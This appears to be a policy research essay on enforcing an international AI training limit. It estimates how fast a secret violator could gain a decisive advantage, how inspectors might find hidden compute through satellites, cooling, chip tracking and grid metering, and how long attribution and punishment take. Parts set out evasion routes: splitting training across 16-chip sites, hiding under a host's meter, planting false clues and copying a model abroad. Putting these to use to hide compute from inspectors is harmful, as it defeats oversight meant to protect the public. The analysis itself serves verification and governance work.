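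A rival who watches only public models can misjudge how fast AI capabilities are improving as well as how advanced they are. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump in capability in 2026 with no lasting change in the rate of progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. METR's researchers saw that evidence because Anthropic invited them in, which a violator would not do, and they published their estimate about a year after the faster progress began.

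Companies can also do much of the work legally before they violate anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. If an agreement came into force after a company had automated most of its research, and the company then moved a copy of its best model to an undeclared site, it would begin its violation with the first step complete and the second well advanced.

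Unless the agreement required companies to declare their unreleased models, an AI inspectorate would have to assume, as the IAEA does, that the violator is well prepared. If it instead based its estimate on the most capable public models, it would overstate the time left.

### Turning research into power

A violator with a superhuman AI researcher would still need a way to disarm its rivals, and the time needed to develop one depends mainly on how much the violator has to build.

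Cyber operations need the least time. An AI system that finds and exploits software flaws can act through existing networks, so a violator might have a usable weapon within weeks of getting the system. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI-enabled cyberweapon could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure. But the attacker would need access to many separate systems, and could not rehearse the whole attack on the real targets without alerting the victim.

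Most other weapons have to be manufactured. *Against racing to AGI* discusses work by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and doubt that states can quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, a military needs large numbers of its most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics is not advancing quickly enough for AI to mass-produce them soon. If so, an excellent drone design would give little advantage until factories had been running for a year or two.

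Industrial power takes longer still to build, though it could eventually grow very fast. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, designs better chips, or automates the whole chip-making industry. The software loop could run inside one company's existing data centres, where a secret project could hide it, and would probably concentrate power in one company or country. Automating the whole industry would involve mines, factories and suppliers in many countries, so power would be more spread out and a secret project could not hide the work.

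The violator must then neutralise its rivals' means of response, including armed forces, allies, economic pressure and sabotage. For a strategic monopoly it would also have to defeat nuclear forces, and experts disagree about whether even a superintelligence could. Hendrycks and colleagues list possible ways, such as sensors that reveal submarines, AI that locates mobile missile launchers, and a missile defence that stops any remaining missiles. Most of these need equipment spread over oceans or continents. They also have to work nearly perfectly the first time, so a cautious government might spend months or years testing them after the AI system finished designing them.

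### Whether a lead would ever become decisive

Even if all of these steps succeed, the violator may still lack a decisive advantage if its rivals are not far enough behind. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI development is more continuous, no single increase in capability would let a system overwhelm all weaker ones. A state might need to reach capability level 30, for example, while its competitors are still at level 15. Proponents of a race seem to imagine instead that there is a level at which a system can overwhelm any weaker one, even one just a level below.

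Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it created an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and undermined existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. Other states could keep up with projects of their own if the improvement were gradual, and they could interfere in time if they saw early on where a project was heading.

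Several factors could keep rivals close to the leader. Catching up may be easier than pushing the frontier forward, since more data and computing power bring diminishing returns. Followers can also train their models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. Delaney adds that if a laggard can still steal models late in an intelligence explosion, a large gap may never open. The six-to-seven-month lag for open-weight models in cybersecurity gives some idea of how short leads have recently been.

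How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast research is moving. If research becomes ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of development at the old pace. Whether rivals six months behind can still defend themselves therefore depends on whether an intelligence explosion happens before they catch up.

*Against racing to AGI* replies that an intelligence explosion would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI. A state that can't control its system does not have a decisive advantage, however powerful the system is. This risk is a good reason for a government not to try for one, but it is less reassuring for deterrence, because a government confident in its engineers might try anyway and rivals could not undo the damage.

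The doubts are also weaker when the violator is cheating on an agreement, because parties that comply with a limit on training stay roughly where they are, while followers in an open race keep advancing. If the secret training project gained one capability level every two months while everyone else stood still, it would lead by fifteen levels after two and a half years, even without an intelligence explosion. Rivals also can't steal from a project they don't know exists. Once they discover it, they can resume their own development, and the sooner they do, the smaller the gap they have to close.

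A decisive lead seems much less certain than its proponents suggest, but a long secret violation is one of the more plausible ways to get one. The doubters' arguments are strongest when the violator is a small project that advances slowly and has to build its weapons from scratch, and weakest when it is a company or state that already has an advanced internal model and a great deal of computing power, and whose rivals are obeying the limit.

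### Three illustrative estimates

Later calculations use the following illustrative numbers for the time to decisive advantage, counted from the start of the violation. These numbers assume consecutive steps, although a real project might save time by overlapping them.

| Step | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a capable system | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
| Automate AI research and improve the system | 3 months | 9 months | 54 months |
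| Turn the result into power | 1 month | 6 months | 36 months |
| Neutralise rivals' means of response | 1 month | 3 months | 18 months |
| Time to advantage | 6 months | 2 years | 10 years |

In the short case, the violator steals a model that can already do nearly all the research, improves its software about as fast as in the r = 2 example, and relies on cyber operations instead of new factories. In the middle case, it needs longer to acquire and adapt a model, spends a few months automating the research, and then improves its software at roughly the pace of the r = 1.2 example, still without large-scale manufacturing. In the long case, it trains its own system, faces the diminishing returns of the r = 0.7 example, and builds weapons in quantity. Someone who accepts the arguments against decisive leads could replace the ten years with "never".

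How likely each of the three cases is depends on who the violator is. With only 5,000 chips, the secret training project would struggle to run enough AI researchers and experiments for the short case, and even the middle case would need favourable assumptions. A company that already had the necessary model and could secretly divert part of a much larger cluster would have a better chance of finishing within six months.

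## Estimating how soon a hidden AI project would be found

How soon anyone would find a secret AI project depends mainly on where its chips are. A violator might divert chips from a data centre that inspectors already visit, build a large new data centre, put the chips in an ordinary building, or spread them over hundreds of small sites. Depending on the choice, the project could be found before it broke any rule or might stay hidden until it had finished.

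### Diverted chips in a registered data centre

A company that runs a prohibited project on registered chips doesn't need a secret data centre, so inspectors would have to detect the project from what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this called compute accounting. The data centre's operator declares what the chips have been running, and inspectors rerun some of the declared jobs to check them. They then compare the total declared work with an estimate of the work the chips did, based on measurements such as power use.

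Records of chip use would have to be very accurate. If a data centre with 100,000 H100s can't account for 1% of its chips' time, the gap is equivalent to a thousand chips, which could reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in about a month. Inspectors who checked the records every month and could spot a gap that small would find the diversion within weeks, but nobody can do this yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research and development. Simple chip counts and cameras would show whether any chips had left the building, but not what the remaining chips were computing.

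### Construction and cooling

A large new data centre gives more warning. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI tracks such sites with satellite images and building permits. The large US sites it followed took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power, roughly what a million American homes use. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, since workers still have to fit it out and install the chips. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, weather permitting.

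An observer could therefore notice the cleared land a year or more before the chips start running, and the finished roof about five months before. Under the draft agreement, the violation begins only when the unmonitored chips exceed the limit, so the punisher could start investigating before then. It would still have to show that the building was meant for AI.

Epoch AI's map of AI data centers suggests how much such a search can miss. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, up from 13 sites with about 15% ten months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More than half of the total was still unmapped, although most owners have little reason to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers find sites mainly through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media. A secret project would try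 to stay out of all of these. Only three of the 86 sites are in China, a gap that Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources.

Once researchers know about a site, they can learn a lot from outside it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, based partly on its cooling equipment. Intelligence agencies presumably do better, but people outside them can't tell by how much.

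Cooling matters because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. *How to Catch a GPU* works out what an observer would notice at different sizes if nobody tried to conceal the site:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
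| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. About 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with an array of them would look odd. The paper concludes that sites of this size are mostly detectable and that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

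The figure of 10,000 comes from a single test of a program that sorted satellite images of buildings. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that more effort might reveal smaller sites. It also warns that observers can't rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively conceals it, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

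The secret training project of several thousand chips falls below this threshold. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and they doubt that such a small load would help anyone looking for secret data centres. If the project moves into an existing building, there is also no construction to notice.

### Sales records and informants

Investigators can look for missing chips instead of searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable, because fewer than twenty factories make advanced AI chips and inspectors could track each chip from there. Future chips could also help verify their own location. A chip would answer coded messages from servers at known locations, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay would limit how far away the chip could be.

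Investigators would have to start with the chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is 200 times what the secret training project would need. Someone who noticed a suspicious order in the sales records could discover a project before it started, but not if its chips were already among the missing million.

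An informant can reveal a site of any size. Baker and colleagues propose six ways of checking compliance, three of which depend on people: rewarding and protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These three need little preparation, but how well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices the violator has and how loyal they are.

Suppose each person who knows about the project has a 1% chance of reporting it in any given year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one person reports it within a year is then 18% if 20 people know and 63% if 100 do. The calculation is less reliable for a government project, because a government can choose people for their loyalty and threaten their families, which gives everyone the same reasons to stay silent.

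### Training spread over many small sites

Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results after every step. Newer methods need much less communication because each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average their changes. A project can therefore divide its chips among sites that are each too small for the agreement to cover.

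*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates how large a training run a violator could complete using ordinary internet connections and sites of no more than 16 H100-equivalents, the most that the draft agreement lets anyone keep unmonitored. Two sites, with about $1.6 million of hardware, could pass 10^24 operations within two years. Reaching 10^25 would take 34 sites and $31 million, and 10^26 would take about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion. The cost rises steeply because averaging many copies of the model wastes work and small sites have too little memory for a model that would make good use of so much computing.

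The lower estimates are more reliable. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the draft's limit, and Rahman's estimate for 10^26 extrapolates far beyond that. But researchers are still improving the methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade, whereas most plans to limit AI through its chips assume that such runs can be detected.

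### Finding small sites by random inspection

Splitting a project up also gives inspectors more sites to find. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates how many buildings they would have to visit in the United States. A site with 16 H100s uses about 26 kW including cooling, as much as 20 American households, so it would stand out in a home. It would also stand out on its own commercial meter because it runs day and night. In a sample of 796 buildings that average at least 50 kW, fewer than 1% had such a steady load in a typical month.

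That leaves sites that share a meter with a much larger business. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice a site that accounts for less than a fifth of its host's electricity, and counts about 235,000 possible hosts. Since electricity data can't narrow these down any further, the inspectors visit hosts at random. If a project has S sites among N possible hosts, the number of visits needed for a probability g of finding at least one site is

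visits = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / d

where d is the chance that inspectors who visit the right host notice the chips. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would need 131 sites for two years. For a 95% chance of finding one of them, with d = 1, the inspectors have to visit 2.26% of the hosts. That is about 5,300 visits over the two years, or 2,649 a year. The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

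Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites:

| Operations | Sites of 16 chips | Visits a year for a 95% chance in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 |

By the same formula, inspectors would need to make about 91,000 visits a year to catch a two-site run at the draft's limit of 10^24. They would probably miss it, but a run that small would hardly matter by Nitze's standard.

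Parshall's 131 sites are far fewer than Rahman's 4,700 for the same computation, even though Parshall uses an adjusted version of Rahman's simulator. The number is lower mainly because Parshall gives the violator faster connections and as much memory as it wants. With the memory limit that Parshall attributes to the draft agreement, the number rises to 298 sites, and inspectors need only 1,172 visits a year, compared with about 75 for 4,700 sites. Fewer sites require more visits, so 131 is a cautious figure for planning inspections.

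Other assumptions favour the inspectors. If they overlook the chips on half of their visits to the right hosts, they need 5,297 visits a year. If they don't know how large the sites are, they need 6,748 even if they overlook nothing. Parshall also tested a simple way of screening meters for added load. It missed between 17% and 26% of the hidden sites it should have caught, with higher rates for smaller sites. Allowing for such misses would nearly double the visits needed to find a 16-chip site.

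The screening test is also slow, because it flags a meter only after consumption has been at least 20% higher for six months. By then, a violator in the previous section's short case would already have its decisive advantage. Faster detectors can pick up a site within hours after it is switched on, at least when they are close to the building, but they raise false alarms. One false alarm a day on each of the 200,000 local power lines in the US would add up to six million a month.

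Electricity companies have some experience with this kind of search. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at perhaps 4,000 sites, each using about as much as 16 H100s. The local utility cut the theft by more than 80%, but it took several years. Parshall cites a Russian report that finding an illegal cryptocurrency mine usually takes several weeks to several months. These searches were easier in one respect than finding a hidden AI site whose host pays for its power, because stolen electricity creates a gap between what the utility supplies and what it bills.

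All of this assumes inspectors can trust the meters, and Parshall sets aside sites that generate their own electricity. The method therefore suits a government searching its own territory. When the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022, they made 18 visits a year, according to Rahman. At that rate, random visits would have a 2% chance of finding any of the 131 sites in two years. Inspectors from a rival state would need tips to choose which buildings to visit.

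A project with all its chips in one building is easier to find if the electricity meters are accurate. A site with 2,048 chips uses 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand places in the US could use that much power without being noticed. At 329 visits a year, inspectors could check nearly all of them in two years. The secret training project would stand out even more, but it is in a third country, whose government may not share its electricity data.

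### Why two years

The two-year window comes from a calculation of how long a training run is worth continuing. Chips get cheaper, methods improve and budgets grow, so a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier with worse equipment. The longest run worth starting lasts

T = 1 / g

Here g is the sum of the annual growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency, and spending on AI.

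The formula follows from a trade-off. Suppose a developer wants the best model by a fixed date and starts T years before it. A longer run performs more operations, in proportion to T, but it has to use older chips, older methods and a smaller budget, which together reduce the result by a factor of e^(−gT). The product T × e^(−gT) is largest when T = 1/g.

The rates are natural logarithms, so tripling each year counts as ln 3, or 1.10. At present, hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, software efficiency by 3 and spending by 3.5. The logarithms add up to 2.67, which makes T about 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that an agreement like the draft would slow this growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year. The logarithms then add up to 0.49, and T is about 740 days.

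T shows when a training run stops being worth continuing, whether or not the resulting model would give anyone power over their rivals. It is different from the time to advantage. The previous section's middle estimate of time to advantage also happens to be two years, but only the first six months are spent obtaining a capable system.

### The chance of finding a project in 4.5 months

If the agreement fails to slow progress, for instance because countries outside it carry on as before, 4.5 months is the more realistic window. Parshall's 95% can't be assumed to hold for that window.

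Suppose the inspectors spread their visits evenly and the violator runs the same 131 sites throughout. The rate of arrival is then nearly constant, at about a 12% chance of discovery each month. The chance of finding a site within t days is

1 − 0.05^(t/740)

which comes to about 43% after 4.5 months. But by then the project has completed less than a fifth of its 10^26 operations. To finish them all in 4.5 months it would need about 5.4 times as many sites, because 740 days is 5.4 times as long as 4.5 months. With that many more sites to find, the inspectors' chance returns to about 95%.

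| Sites | Running time | Operations completed | Chance that inspectors find a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 | 2 years | 10^26 | 95% |
| 131 | 4.5 months | 2 × 10^25 | 43% |
| about 710 | 4.5 months | 10^26 | 95% |

The 43% chance of discovery applies to a violator that needs only about 2 × 10^25 operations and can stop after 4.5 months. A punisher can also use it as the chance that a 131-site project has been found by then. If the violator needs the full 10^26 operations within 4.5 months, the chance of discovery is 95%.

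Rahman notes that a longer operation gives investigators more time, while a faster one needs more sites and money. If inspections are random, the two effects cancel out, because the chance of discovery depends on the number of sites multiplied by how long they run. Hurrying still brings discovery forward. Inspectors have an even chance of finding one of 131 sites after five to six months, but one of 710 sites after only one month.

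### Falling computing requirements

A violator is more likely to stay hidden if its project needs less computing, and ordinary progress in software will reduce that need. If the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, as in an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, a project that needs 10,000 H100s now will need only about 1,000 in two years. That reduction will take it from mostly detectable by satellite to hard to distinguish from a hotel.

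The same progress would make random inspections less effective. After two years of it, a run that once needed 10^26 operations would need about 10^25, and inspectors would have to make more than 20,000 visits a year instead of 2,649. If an agreement held software progress to 50% a year, as Rahman assumes, they would have to make about 5,900. Restricting research on more efficient training could therefore help detection as much as hiring thousands of inspectors. Chips are also becoming more energy-efficient, so each site will use less electricity and produce less heat.

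### From finding a site to detecting a violation

Inspectors who find a site may not know who is using it. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they rent much of it to others. For example, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. Even for sites whose owners aren't hiding, Epoch AI marks some of its information about owners and users as "likely" or "speculative", according to Globaia.

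The secret training project would be an obvious violation once inspectors got inside, since thousands of unregistered chips in one building far exceed the limit. But a site with 16 H100s is within the limit, so inspectors would have to show that its chips were working with others elsewhere, and Rahman doubts they always could. Parshall's 95% is therefore the chance of finding one site, and inspectors might need weeks or months more to establish a violation.

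## Estimating how long it takes to name the culprit and respond

Once someone has found the building, the punisher still has to establish who is behind it, agree on a penalty and impose it. Nobody has yet punished a secret AI project, so estimates of how long this takes have to come from other offences. Cyberattacks are probably the closest match. Governments have publicly named hackers for more than a decade, and hackers, like the owner of the secret training project, work through intermediaries and deny responsibility.

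### Six cases

In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators, and five people died. In 2014, hackers wiped the computers of Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. WannaCry and NotPetya were malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017. In the SolarWinds case, hackers hid a backdoor in a software company's routine updates, which gave them a way into thousands of networks. The latest case is the theft of more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

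| Case | Act | Discovery | Public attribution | First penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters | 18 September 2001 | 4 October 2001 | 6 August 2008 | None, as the suspect had died |
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | Same day | 19 December 2014 | 2 January 2015 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | Same day | 19 December 2017 | 6 September 2018 |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Same day | 15 February 2018 | 15 March 2018 |
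| SolarWinds | March 2020 | 13 December 2020 | 15 April 2021 | 15 April 2021 |
| Binance | 29 October 2026 | Same day | 31 October 2026 | 12 November 2026 (seizure of funds) |

The attribution dates are those on which the US government formally named a culprit. They give these intervals:

| Case | Act to discovery | Discovery to attribution | Attribution to penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
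| Anthrax letters | 16 days | 6.8 years | No penalty | No penalty |
| Sony Pictures | 0 days | 25 days | 14 days | 39 days |
| WannaCry | 0 days | 221 days | 261 days | 482 days |
| NotPetya | 0 days | 233 days | 28 days | 261 days |
| SolarWinds | About 9 months | 123 days | 0 days | About 13 months |
| Binance | 0 days | 2 days | 12 days | 14 days |

From discovery to attribution, the median is just under six months. The mean is 17 months, almost entirely because of the anthrax case.

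In four of the six cases, the victims knew within hours that something was wrong because their computers stopped working or their money disappeared. SolarWinds is a better guide to a secret AI project because those hackers were spying and wanted to stay unnoticed. Its starting date is debatable, since the altered updates went out in March 2020 but the hackers had been inside the company's network since at least September 2019. Counting from the earlier date would add half a year.

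### Tracing the owner

Investigators usually identify hackers by comparing an attack with earlier ones. If the tools, servers and working habits match those of a known group, they have a suspect. This is one likely reason the FBI was able to blame North Korea only two days after the Binance theft (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). It linked the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking operation it had already blamed for stealing $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025 (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The five suspects in the secret training project would have no such record, at least the first time.

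A violator can also slow the investigation down. Binance's chief executive said that the attackers' software destroyed itself and its traces as they went. *Attribution and Operational Art* (Floyd 2018), a US Air Force intelligence officer's advice to military planners, treats delay as one of the attacker's aims. The victim can't start responding until it detects the attack, so the attacker tries to delay first detection and then attribution. It can do this by leaving as few traces as possible or by planting clues that point to someone else. False clues should work especially well when there are already several plausible culprits.

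Investigators would have to trace the chips and the money to find the owner of the secret training project. They might start with the holding company that owns the building, then ask a foreign registry who owns the holding company, a bank who funds that owner, and a reseller who placed the order for the chips. They can't send each request until the previous one is answered. If four requests take six weeks each, the search lasts about five and a half months, even if every office cooperates.

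An investigation may also identify the wrong culprit. In the anthrax case, the US attorney general publicly called the scientist Steven Hatfill a "person of interest" in 2002. Hatfill was innocent, and the government eventually paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Geneticists had to develop new methods to trace the spores to a flask at an army laboratory, and more than a hundred people had access to that flask. Investigators settled on Bruce Ivins, who worked there, but he killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Tracing a cluster of chips to a company could also leave it unclear who was responsible, because investigators would still have to show whether a government had ordered the project, tolerated it or known nothing about it.

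An agreement could shorten this stage by changing what the punisher has to prove. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate with verification could itself count as a violation, and that others could presume the refusing party was hiding a more serious one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. If the country hosting the building refused to admit inspectors, the other parties could penalise that country without waiting to learn who owned the chips. This would pressure the host, but it would deter the owner only if the owner cared what happened to the host.

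### Private and public attribution

Governments often know who is responsible well before they announce it. In June 2017, a month after WannaCry, the *Washington Post* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had linked it to North Korea's spy agency with moderate confidence. The White House publicly accused North Korea six months later. The CIA reportedly concluded in November 2017 that Russian military intelligence was behind NotPetya, three months before the public statement. In the SolarWinds case, US agencies said within 23 days of the discovery that the hackers were "likely Russian in origin", but the government took another hundred days to name the Russian foreign intelligence service.

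Germany took longer to officially name a culprit. Hackers broke into its air traffic control agency in August 2024, and media reports soon pointed to Russia, according to *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026). The government did not officially blame the Russian group APT28 until December 2025.

Protecting sources explains some of this. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack, it published only part of its evidence, and many independent security experts were unconvinced. The *New York Times* reported a month later that American spies had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. Publishing what they had seen would have convinced more people, but it would also have shown North Korea where to look for the spies.

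A punisher that can act alone on secret evidence may therefore be ready months earlier than the dates of public statements suggest. If it needs other countries to join in, it has to show them evidence. The best evidence against a hidden AI project would probably come from an informant or an intercepted conversation, and revealing it would endanger the source.

### Persuading allies

The response to NotPetya shows that acting as a group of countries can add years to the delay. The United States penalised the Russian military intelligence service, the GRU, 261 days after the attack. The European Union imposed its first cyber sanctions in July 2020, more than three years after NotPetya and WannaCry and long after the culprits had been named. RUSI's *The EU Tiptoes into Cyber Sanctions Regimes* describes the sanctions as covering both attacks, among others.

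The EU had no legal procedure for sanctioning hackers until May 2019, so nearly two years of the delay went into creating one. Its members then had to agree unanimously, although they did not share a view of the evidence. Bendiek and Schulze (2021), in *Attribution*, found that member states have very different technical and intelligence capabilities, and that attribution takes a long time and depends on intelligence from NATO partners. Schulze told PortSwigger, for *Cyber sanctions can send a powerful message*, that each state carries out its own attribution and its own political and legal assessment.

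South Korea was similarly cautious after the Binance theft, even though North Korea was accused. Five days after the FBI's statement, a South Korean official said the government had not begun discussing sanctions because the circumstances were not fully established, according to The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026). The foreign ministry was reviewing possible measures but had not decided on any. The US State Department called on governments to work together but did not say whether it had shared its findings with South Korea.

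Joint accusations are "exceptionally rare", according to EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, an online tool from a European research project that records cyber incidents. Usually a single state makes the accusation, and less often several states make it independently. If an AI agreement required a joint finding before any penalty, its members would routinely have to do something that governments hardly ever do now.

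Baker and colleagues worry that states could abuse verification tools that also serve as a means of enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would protect an innocent state from a rival's accusation, but each added approval would give a guilty state more time before it faced a response.

The standard of proof also depends on the penalty, and a higher standard nearly always means a longer wait. Sanctions generally don't require proof of criminal guilt, as RUSI points out, though a government still has to justify them to the public. Criminal charges require evidence that prosecutors can show to a court. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry almost nine months before imposing its first penalty for the attack. On the day it imposed that penalty, it also unsealed charges against a North Korean programmer, with a 179-page FBI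 affidavit.

### Carrying out the punishment

A government can prepare a penalty while it is still investigating. In the SolarWinds case, the United States named the Russian foreign intelligence service and announced sanctions on the same day, so the last interval in the table is zero. The total response time equals the sum of the stages only if each stage starts when the previous one ends, and a well-organised government would overlap them.

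The fastest action in any of the six cases did not require identifying a culprit. Investigators only had to know which accounts held the stolen Binance funds, and they froze some of the money within minutes, according to the US Secret Service in the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). On 12 November, Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026) reported that the department had court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion. By 23 November, the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion.

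This is hardly a penalty, since it only takes back part of what the thieves stole. They were also moving the rest out of reach. A blockchain analysis firm counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets within days, with money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. One researcher told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly sells stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. Any freeze after that sale takes money from the launderers, because North Korea has already been paid.

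The owner of a secret AI project could try the same thing by copying its model to another country as soon as inspectors arrived. Some penalties would also be slow to work. Cutting off the supply of new chips, for example, would do little to a project that already had the several thousand it needed.

The dates in the table are therefore too early in one respect, because they record when a government announced a penalty, while response time runs until the penalty takes effect. The first sanctions over Sony applied to three organisations and ten people in a country already under heavy sanctions, so it is hard to say when, or whether, they had any effect.

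### The accusation against six Chinese AI companies

The closest AI case concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a huge scale since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but say that these companies broke the American companies' terms of use and evaded their regional restrictions.

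Microsoft's security researchers reportedly saw suspicious extraction of data through OpenAI's service in the autumn of 2024, and OpenAI said publicly in January 2025 that it had evidence against DeepSeek. The three agencies made their joint accusation more than nineteen months later. If the practice began in late 2024, official attribution took nearly two years, and detection accounted for very little of that time.

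The companies had made investigators' work harder by sending their requests through many providers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". Even so, the suspects were well-known firms that published their models, whereas the owner of the secret training project would publish nothing.

The evidence was also still imprecise after all that time. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. An accused company could use such errors to dispute the accusation, even though they don't show that it is false. About the Chinese government's role, the agencies said only that it was "likely" aware.

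The agencies recommended that American AI companies immediately start detecting suspicious use, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing intelligence with one another. These are forms of denial rather than punishment. By then, DeepSeek had been benefiting for more than a year and a half, having released R1, one of the models in question, in January 2025. Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun appear in the agencies' chronology only after OpenAI's complaint, so an accusation without a penalty apparently did little to discourage them.

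### Why the averages are too short

Large datasets seem to support a more optimistic estimate than the six cases do. EuRepoC finds that most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident and that the average time is falling. But a significant number come much later, some after 50 months or more.

The four-month figure includes reports by security companies, leaks by officials, and claims by hackers who name themselves to frighten a victim or win attention. Official accusations and legal charges, which a punisher would normally act on, take longer. The average is also falling partly because recent incidents haven't had time to show long delays. An incident that began six months ago can't yet have an attribution time of four years.

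A more serious problem is that unsolved cases have no attribution time, so they are left out of the average. In 2025, many attacks in the EU hit companies that provide digital services to local government, and Bendiek and colleagues report that most of these attacks were still unattributed in February 2026. Of the 41 ransomware attacks they tracked in the EU, only 23 had a publicly named culprit, even though ransomware gangs usually identify themselves to collect the ransom.

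Suppose investigators detect ten violations and work on each for up to two years. They identify the culprits in four cases, after 2, 3, 4 and 7 months, and never solve the other six. The average for the solved cases is four months. A better estimate divides the number of solved cases by all the months of investigation:

rate of attribution = 4 / (2 + 3 + 4 + 7 + 6 × 24) = 4 / 160 = 2.5% per month

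If that rate is constant, the average wait is 40 months, ten times the estimate from the solved cases alone. This estimate is too low if some of the six cases can't be solved, because the rate then falls as the easy cases run out.

The calculation can't correct for violations that nobody detects, since they are not among the ten. Datasets also miss these violations, and their rules for including cases can leave out more. EuRepoC (2023), for example, lists an attack by a state as one of the grounds for recording an incident, so an attack can qualify because someone has blamed a state for it. The six cases above are an even more selective sample, because they are famous and five of them ended in some kind of penalty.

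Governments often know the culprit some months before they say so, which makes attribution look slower than it is. But this affects only the cases they eventually solve. For a project designed to stay secret, the unsolved cases missing from the data probably matter more.

### Three illustrative estimates

The following figures for the secret training project begin when someone finds the building. They assume that the stages follow one another.

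| Stage | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 1 month | 6 months | 24 months |
| Decision | 2 weeks | 2 months | 6 months |
| Execution | 2 weeks | 1 month | 6 months |
| Total after detection | 2 months | 9 months | 3 years |

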